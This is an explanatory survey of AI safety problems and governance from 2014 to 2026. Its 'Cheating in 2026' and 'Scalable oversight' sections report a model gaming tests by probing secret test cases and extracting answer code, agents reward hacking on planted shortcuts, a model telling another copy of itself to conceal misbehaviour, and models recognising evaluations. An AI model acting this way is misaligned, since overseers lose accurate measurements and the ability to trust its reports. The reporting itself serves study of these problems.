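### Choosing a good action instead of the best

An incomplete objective does most harm when an agent pursues extreme strategies. An agent told to make money on the stock market, for example, might find that its best plan causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that settles for a good plan, which she called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's summary of her 2015 paper, a quantilizer starts with a range of ordinary actions, which might be weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks them by expected utility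 and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

Suppose a person has 1,000 equally likely ways of doing a job, and one of them causes hidden damage with a cost of 1. The person's expected cost is 0.001. With q = 0.05, the quantilizer chooses among the best 50. At worst, the harmful action is one of those 50, which gives an expected cost of 1/50 = 0.02. A machine that always took the top-ranked action would cause the damage every time if the harmful action ranked first. In general,

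expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of ordinary behaviour ÷ q

The bound holds because selecting the top fraction makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Unlike most safeguards of the period, it works without anyone knowing what the hidden cost is, but ordinary behaviour must be safe. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that a teacher may forget to mention some failures, but should not forget mistakes she often makes herself.

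MIRI's summary also addresses the objection that an agent looking for a good enough plan might build a second agent that looks for the best one. A quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do. However, Taylor found that quantilizers perform badly in repeated games. In an invented example, disaster requires the same reckless choice twice in a row, and a person makes that choice 1 per cent of the time. The person's risk is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. A quantilizer that chooses separately each time, with q = 0.05, could make the reckless choice 20 per cent of the time, for a risk of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That is 400 times the person's risk, whereas the limit for a single choice is 20 times.

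The penalty that stops a chatbot from straying too far from its original model during training on human feedback has a similar purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the most popular version as standard in most such training as of 2026:

reward used in training = reward model's score − λ × distance from the original model

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Some policies can then collect unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might.

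### How rewards go wrong

A system that hacks its reward scores well without completing its task, unlike one that completes the task but causes damage as a side effect. Amodei and colleagues thought that reward hacking was a general problem with several common causes, and that it would become more frequent as agents grew more capable.

Many rewards rely on imperfect observation. A robot that loses points for every mess it sees can score well by closing its eyes. Other rewards rely on a measure that normally accompanies success. If a robot that cleans well uses more bleach, a designer might reward it for using bleach, and it could pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A reward can also strengthen itself. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks,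 and one that had a brief run of luck may stay on top permanently.

Complicated software has more bugs for an agent to exploit. Every reward, even the score in a board game, comes from a physical device that a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with. The agents with a delusion box similarly replaced their own inputs. If a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

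The six suggested about ten remedies and found weaknesses in most of them:

- A cap on the reward removes the attraction of unlikely jackpots, but a robot can still close its eyes.
- Several different rewards are harder to fool than one, unless the same trick works on all of them.
- A reward that engineers train in advance and then freeze is safe from the agent's influence, but it can't learn from later mistakes.
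- A second agent could look for situations that the first rates highly and people rate badly. It would have to be better at finding faults than the first agent is at exploiting them.
- An agent could lose points for *planning* to overwrite its reward, before the new reward takes effect.
- Designers could plant a tempting flaw as a tripwire and stop any agent that used it, though a capable agent might recognise the trap.

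### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Amodei, by then at OpenAI, described a simple example of a faulty reward function in *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. They had trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

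Hitting the same few targets repeatedly can earn more points than finishing a race. In a hypothetical one-minute race that passes 30 targets worth 10 points each, finishing earns 300 points. Hitting three targets that reappear every five seconds earns 30 points each time, and doing so 12 times in the same minute earns 360.

DeepMind (2020) explained the result as a case of reward shaping, in which designers give an agent points along the way to make a task easier to learn. These points can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that the agent earns points for progress and loses the same number when it loses that progress. Under such a scheme, a boat that returns to its starting place gains nothing from the trip.

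OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate people, who nearly all try to finish the race, or giving it a little human feedback. The agent could also learn from many similar games that races have a finishing line. But an agent used to games with a small penalty for driving off the road might be just as willing to leave the road where doing so was dangerous.

### Pictures that fool networks

A reward that depends on an idea such as "clean" needs a trained network to recognise what is clean, and researchers had recently learned how easy such networks are to fool. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an accurate classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

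In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation. A network adds up many small contributions, so tiny changes that all push towards the wrong answer can have a large total effect. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.007 and lowering the rest by the same amount increases the total by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 7. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his colleagues changed each pixel by 0.007 in a photograph that a network had labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

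They also found that training on adversarial examples reduced one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent in a test on handwritten digits. Later researchers improved the defences but did not find a complete one. Lehman mentions related work in which Nguyen and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce patterns that a network confidently misidentified.

These results matter for safety because an agent that maximises a learned reward searches for whatever the network scores most highly. If a strange arrangement of an office scores higher than a clean office, the agent may find it without an attacker's help. Amodei and colleagues suggested using defences against adversarial examples, but noted that these would address only some kinds of reward hacking.

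### Cheating in 2026

By 2026, reward hacking was interfering with attempts to measure what AI could do. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

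In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in trial submissions to discover what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
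| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the last is above the 50 per cent line. METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It thought, based on other evidence, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

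The usual score may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates its ability to do the work the tester intended. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review the report, but METR wrote that this did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own documentation, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

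More than one company's models show this behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine learning tasks, much like the tripwires the 2016 agenda had suggested, and judged 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. Prompts that drew attention to valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain all of the reward hacking. The rate applies to tasks with a deliberately tempting flaw, and ordinary work may contain fewer such flaws.

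There is also evidence that such habits spread. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) summarises research from 2025 in which models trained on harmless hacks went on to invent new ones and sometimes behaved badly in unrelated ways. In some experiments, hacking appeared together with deception and acts resembling sabotage. Unlike the program steering the boat in the lagoon, these models could often describe the rule they broke.

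### Scalable oversight

A person could judge the cleaning robot's work by inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do that for every training run. Engineers therefore use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible or the owner looks pleased. These signals miss some side effects and can lead to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues wanted machines to learn from a few careful evaluations and many quick ones.

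"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward only occasionally, or has to ask for it, but still has to do well the rest of the time. The agent would learn which easily obtained signals to trust. Suppose a full inspection of a cleaning robot's work takes two hours and asking "is the room clean?" takes one minute. With 20 hours of human attention, the owner could make ten inspections, or five inspections and 600 short answers. The five inspections would show how reliable the short answers were. They would also give the robot less reason to hide dirt under the rug, but only if the inspector looked there, so that good answers were followed by a bad inspection.

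Another proposal was to arrange agents in a hierarchy. The top agent would receive rare rewards for large goals and set smaller goals for the agents below it, which would get frequent rewards for meeting them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that the lower agents might then hack the rewards set by the agent above.

The reward models used to train chatbots put part of this programme into practice, since they let a few human judgements stand in for many. By 2026 the harder problem was overseeing agents whose work people could not fully follow. Developers read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, or have other programs read it. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. It approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions might learn to leave them out.

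METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so obviously, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. But OpenAI had reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might only have become better at hiding it, and that an outside test before release could not tell which was true. Better oversight would therefore require access to the company's internal systems as well as more human attention.

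### Safe exploration

A learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not know. The simplest methods choose some actions at random, which is harmless in an Atari game but can crash a helicopter. Engineers could program the helicopter to climb whenever it came too near the ground, but such rules work only when the designers can foresee the dangers. That is harder for a power grid, which can fail in far more ways.

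Researchers had studied safe exploration more than any of the other four problems. One line of work changed what the agent maximises. Suppose a new way of mopping earns 12 points 99 per cent of the time and loses 100 points the rest of the time, while the old way always earns 10. The new way earns 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 100 = 10.88 points on average, so an ordinary agent prefers it, but an agent that judges each method by its worst result keeps to the old one. Amodei and colleagues noted that nobody had yet tested these methods with deep networks. A very cautious agent may also learn little.

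Agents could also learn from human demonstrations, practise in simulation, or explore only where they could recover from a mistake, as a drone can when it flies well above the ground. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and recovery requires a trustworthy backup that can take over. Agents could ask a person before taking risky actions, but unless they can tell which actions are risky, they will need more oversight than people can provide.

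Language models have made part of the problem easier. They are trained on a vast amount of human writing, so they can predict that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous without trying it. Researchers also commonly test agents on simulated tasks before real ones. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* used only existing tests, with no real users, and urged others to study safeguards before releasing such systems. But GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in METR's tests, which shows that an agent may also explore the limits of its practice environment. Some researchers are therefore also studying what happens after a mistake. For *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compared videos of agents repairing harm and judged the agents by what they had actually fixed.

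### Distributional shift

The last problem arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. A robot that has never seen a pet may try to wash the office cat with soap. A speech program trained on clear recordings will do badly in a noisy room. Amodei and colleagues had seen such programs remain highly confident in their wrong answers, and they thought this false confidence was the main danger. A doctor, for example, may check a diagnosis only if the program marks it as doubtful.

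One remedy gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions:

weight of an example = how common it is in the new conditions ÷ how common it was in training

Suppose the robot did 90 per cent of its training on tiles and 10 per cent on carpet, and it makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time on tiles and 20 per cent on carpet. Its error rate in training is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 per cent. For an office with equal areas of tile and carpet, weighting the tile examples by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and the carpet examples by 0.5/0.1 = 5 gives a predicted error rate of 11 per cent.

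If carpet had been rarer in training, a few examples would have received very large weights and made the estimate unreliable. Weighting also cannot help with a cat that never appeared in training. The method assumes that the right way to clean a given surface is the same in the new office as in training, and nobody can test that assumption without correct answers from the new office.

Amodei and colleagues were more interested in programs that could estimate their own error rate without access to the right answers. If two programs answer the same yes-or-no questions and make mistakes independently, each with probability e, they disagree with probability 2 × e × (1 − e). If they disagree on 18 per cent of questions and both are usually right, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. But programs trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, which would make this estimate too low.

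An agent that recognised unfamiliar conditions would still have to decide what to do. It could ask a person, move closer to a speaker it could not hear, or try something on a small scale first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described such responses as largely unexplored. It also suggested training on many different kinds of data, which Amodei and others had found helpful for speech recognition.

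Developers have since taken that suggestion much further, and today's models handle far more variety than those of 2016. But an agent can keep its skills in new conditions and still pursue the wrong aim. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on levels of the game *CoinRun* in which a coin always lay at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

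Testing can itself create a shift if a model can detect that it is being tested. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. A model that does this may behave differently in real use, so good results before release are weaker evidence than they would be for a model that could not detect tests.

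## Company boards, government plans and shared principles, 2014–2017

A method for building a safe machine helps only if developers use it, and a developer who is racing a rival or losing money has a reason to skip it. Between 2014 and 2017, companies, universities and governments therefore tried to set rules for developers through contracts, charity law, official plans and signed principles. Most of these gave nobody outside the company any power to enforce them.

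### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $500 million. The deal reportedly required Google to set up an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* said it had no idea what that meant. The companies did not mention the board when they announced the sale, and the public learned of it from a leak.

The Guardian reported on the board three years later in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told the newspaper that, as far as he knew, Google had not made the best financial offer. He thought DeepMind had accepted it partly because of the board. DeepMind would not say who the members were or what they discussed. In January 2016 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said only that the board had met and that its purpose so far was to educate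 its members. Nick Bostrom defended the silence because he thought it more important to set up a board for long-term questions well than quickly. He could not think of another small company that had arranged such a check on its buyer.

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for the magazine *1843*, gives the fullest account of the board's powers. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract, called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever anyone created it. Another source said that all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

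If this account is right, the board had legal power over AGI, which did not yet exist. That power depended heavily on how the contract defined AGI and who would decide whether a program qualified. A program that read eye scans would presumably not have counted, so the contract would not have limited what Google did with it. If Google broke the agreement, the obvious plaintiff was DeepMind, which Google owned. DeepMind also needed Google's money, since it lost £282 million in 2017. Hodson thought Hassabis also had power because his researchers were loyal to him and Google did not want to lose them to a competitor.

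DeepMind set up a separate panel for its work with British hospitals, and this one was public. Its members were unpaid and free to criticise the company, but they could not overrule it. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, replied that members' freedom to speak made it unusually radical. In November 2018 DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice before announcing that Google would absorb its health division. Two years earlier Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, had promised that patients' data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

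The main board did not become the independent body that DeepMind's founders wanted. According to the interview *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, the terms of sale also ruled out military uses, and Hassabis secretly pressed Google's leaders for independent oversight from 2016 to 2019. Google's parent company ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that DeepMind's managers had proposed a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

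Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two internal councils that now review the company's projects. Two executives chair one, and co-founder Shane Legg leads the other. They know the technology well, but they work for the company. Google's published AI principles included a pledge not to build weapons until February 2025, when Google removed it.

### OpenAI's founding promises

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, did not want Google to build AGI first. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this message and others made public through Musk's later lawsuit or published by OpenAI in its defence.

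Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. The group would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, and "safety should be a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Researchers might become rich, but their pay would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

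In November Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts mention this requirement. Of all the ideas in the founding emails, this one came closest to an enforceable safeguard, because directors could block a release and an employer can dismiss someone who breaks a contract. But it applied only to releases, and a dangerous system could do harm during testing.

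OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Its incorporation papers, quoted in PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, described a nonprofit that was not set up "for the private gain of any person". Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding so that the group would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to pay whatever other donors did not, and eventually gave $38 million.

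The founders also promised to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, another founder, said that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* objects with a hypothetical race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he trusts it, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr Good has a three-year lead and needs two years for testing, he can finish a year ahead by keeping his design secret. If he publishes it, Dr Amoral can skip the tests and win.

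When a correspondent sent Musk this objection in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, so the founders had privately accepted a limit on openness within a month of the launch. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or its training data.

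### From charity to company

OpenAI's founders began to reconsider its nonprofit structure when they estimated their costs. By July 2017 Sutskever thought AGI might need up to $10 billion in hardware, far more than donors had given. OpenAI (2024) maintains that Musk agreed to a for-profit company that summer but then demanded a majority of the shares and full control. His colleagues refused, partly because they did not want any one person to control AGI. Musk then threatened to stop his donations unless they committed to the nonprofit. In a private note that November, Brockman wrote that they could not honestly say they were committed, because "it was a lie" if they became a company three months later. Musk left the board in February 2018.

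In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not do so against the wishes of the employees and the largest investor without putting the company at risk.

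OpenAI removed the profit cap in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law in those states, allowed the change after obtaining commitments, including one that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions.

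Musk had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. He wanted them removed from their posts, the for-profit company dissolved, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had attached no conditions to his gifts and wanted to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyers announced an appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core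 Claims Untested*).

Rich Stanton concluded in the PC Gamer article that Musk had a point. The documents show Altman repeatedly assuring Musk that OpenAI would be a nonprofit. But Musk had questioned that structure in November 2015, when he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The emails are good evidence of what the founders wanted in 2015, but no court has decided whether the emails created a duty that a donor could enforce.

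### The Partnership on AI

The DeepMind and OpenAI arrangements each applied to one organisation. In September 2016, Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Its first chairmen were Suleyman and Eric Horvitz, who had helped lead the 2009 panel on the future of AI. Apple joined in January 2017.

The partnership was meant to study good practice, publish recommendations and bring the companies together with charities and academics. Members agreed to general tenets, including making AI robust and opposing uses that would violate human rights. The partnership could not inspect a member's systems or fine a company that ignored its advice, and it depended on the companies for money.

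The partnership has since published guidance on synthetic media and on the safe release of large models. In 2020 it launched a public database of AI incidents, a much more systematic version of the list that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had compiled. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the partnership that year, saying it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved. Such a forum can help companies that want advice, but it has little influence over a company that has already decided to do something else.

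### The Stanford study

Horvitz also started Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which succeeded the 2009 panel and commissions a new report every few years. The first, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, appeared in September 2016. In it, a panel of 17 people led by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, considered how AI might affect a typical North American city, including its transport, hospitals and police.

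Stone's panel largely agreed with its predecessor about the danger of losing control of AI. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or seemed likely to soon. It also advised against regulating "AI" in general, since the term had no clear definition and the risks of a self-driving car differ from those of a program that recommends medical treatments.

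The panel wanted governments to hire more people who understood AI, and wanted funders to spend more on studying its social effects. It also recommended removing legal obstacles to outside scrutiny. American laws against hacking and breaking copy protection were vague enough that a researcher who tested a company's program for bias might fear prosecution.

These were recommendations from academics, and nobody had to follow them. Their advantage is that later panels can check them. The next panel, which reported in 2021, thought understanding AI's harms had become more urgent because AI had moved from the laboratory into so many people's lives.

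### The White House plans

The American government held a series of public workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. On 12 October the White House released a national plan for AI research and *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report with 23 recommendations.

The report treated safety and control as an engineering problem. A system that works in a laboratory may fail outside it because of events its designers did not expect. Engineers who build aircraft, bridges and power plants have long tested for such failures and documented why they believe a design is safe. The report urged them to work with AI researchers towards a mature field of "AI safety engineering", nearly the phrase that Yampolskiy says he coined in 2010.

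The committee behind the report expected general AI to be at least decades away and thought that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It argued that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should do almost the same things in the near term, which were to deal with the safety, security and privacy faults that people could already see and to pay for research on longer-term problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made a similar case for practical research four months earlier. The argument is sound as long as solutions for weak systems also work for strong ones. It is less convincing for problems that appear only in very capable systems, such as the ability to recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

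The research plan took the long-term problems more seriously than the report's conclusion suggests. One of its seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure, and it discussed programs that might rewrite themselves repeatedly. It called for research on:

- systems that monitor whether their behaviour still fits their designers' original goals
- confinement of systems during testing
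- machines that infer what their users value
- goals that provably survive self-modification

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey had covered all these ideas two years earlier, when few officials had shown any interest in them.

The plan was a guide for federal agencies, which had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. It did not set a budget for safety or require anything of companies, and the president who commissioned it left office three months later. His successor's administration still kept all seven strategies when it updated the plan in 2019.

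The report also recommended that companies tell the government how AI was progressing and whether important milestones were near. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and the results of their safety tests. A presidential order gives stronger protection than a request, but the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

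### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute had gathered signatures for a short open letter in 2015, and two years later it wanted something more detailed. From 5 to 8 January 2017, more than a hundred researchers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers met at Asilomar, the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975 and the AI panel in 2009.

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they agreed on a text:

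1. The organisers collected opinions on how to manage AI from earlier reports, and condensed them into a list of principles by looking for overlaps.
2. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list.
3. Small groups discussed it at Asilomar, added several principles, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one.
4. The attendees voted on every version. The organisers kept only those with the support of at least 90 per cent.

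This left 23 principles, of which five covered research, 13 covered ethics and values, and five covered longer-term issues. The voting rule ensured broad support for each principle but not for the list as a whole. If one person in ten had objected to each principle, and the objections were unrelated, only about 9 per cent (0.9^23) would have accepted all 23. Real objections tend to come from the same few people, so the true share was probably much higher.

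The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) states that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principle on racing calls on development teams to cooperate actively so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Other principles call for highly autonomous systems to have goals that match human values, and for precautions against catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact.

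The list treats an intelligence explosion as something to prepare for, which the 2009 panel had been reluctant to do. But none of these principles settles how it would be applied. A developer can decide that verification is not feasible. If two companies both want to test for six months, the racing principle gives neither a way to check that the other is doing so. The principle on self-improvement does not define rapid growth or specify the measures or who would impose them.

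More than 5,700 people eventually signed, about 1,800 of them researchers in AI or robotics. The signatories included Hassabis, Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some supporters had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on what AI could do, but worried that it implied superhuman machines were coming soon. He was more concerned about unemployment and about terrorists who might program an AI system to kill people. Yampolskiy defended the same principle by comparing it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that people who had prepared for the worst would still be safe if AI turned out weaker than expected.

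Bill Hibbard argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the list asked for too little openness. Its two transparency principles cover the reasons for court decisions and for harms that have already happened. Hibbard expected many actions of advanced systems to be too complex or subtle for people to notice, so he wanted developers to disclose what a system was for and how it worked. Such a rule would also have helped outsiders learn what DeepMind's ethics board was overseeing.

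### Agreement and enforcement

The most common criticism of such principles is that nothing happens to people who break them. In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, compared AI developers with doctors, who also rely on broad ethical principles. Doctors have a legal duty to their patients, a long tradition of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can take away their licences. AI developers had none of these, so he expected agreement on principles to hide disagreement about what the principles required.

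The history of race avoidance supports him. In February 2016, Musk had written to his OpenAI colleagues that they must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". He and Hassabis both signed the racing principle a year later, and their companies went on competing. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough.

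Supporters can reply that people need to agree on what they want before anyone can write a law about it. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference, thought the work especially difficult because the field had "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Many other bodies published principles over the next few years. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of 36 such documents at Harvard, remarks in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous?* (2020) on how far they had converged on general themes. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a 2018 resolution, which expresses an opinion and creates no duties, and 42 countries adopted principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2019.

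This is a reasonable defence of the principles as a first step. It is hard to tell how much they contributed to later laws, because ChatGPT's success in 2022 would have pushed governments to act in any case.

By 2026 some duties were binding. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Regulators can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, so a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

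Governments still use voluntary promises. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and four other American companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The outside auditor goes beyond what Google is known to have offered DeepMind in 2014, but the accord has no legal force. In February 2026 Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the Asilomar conference, had argued that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that legislators should write the limits into law.
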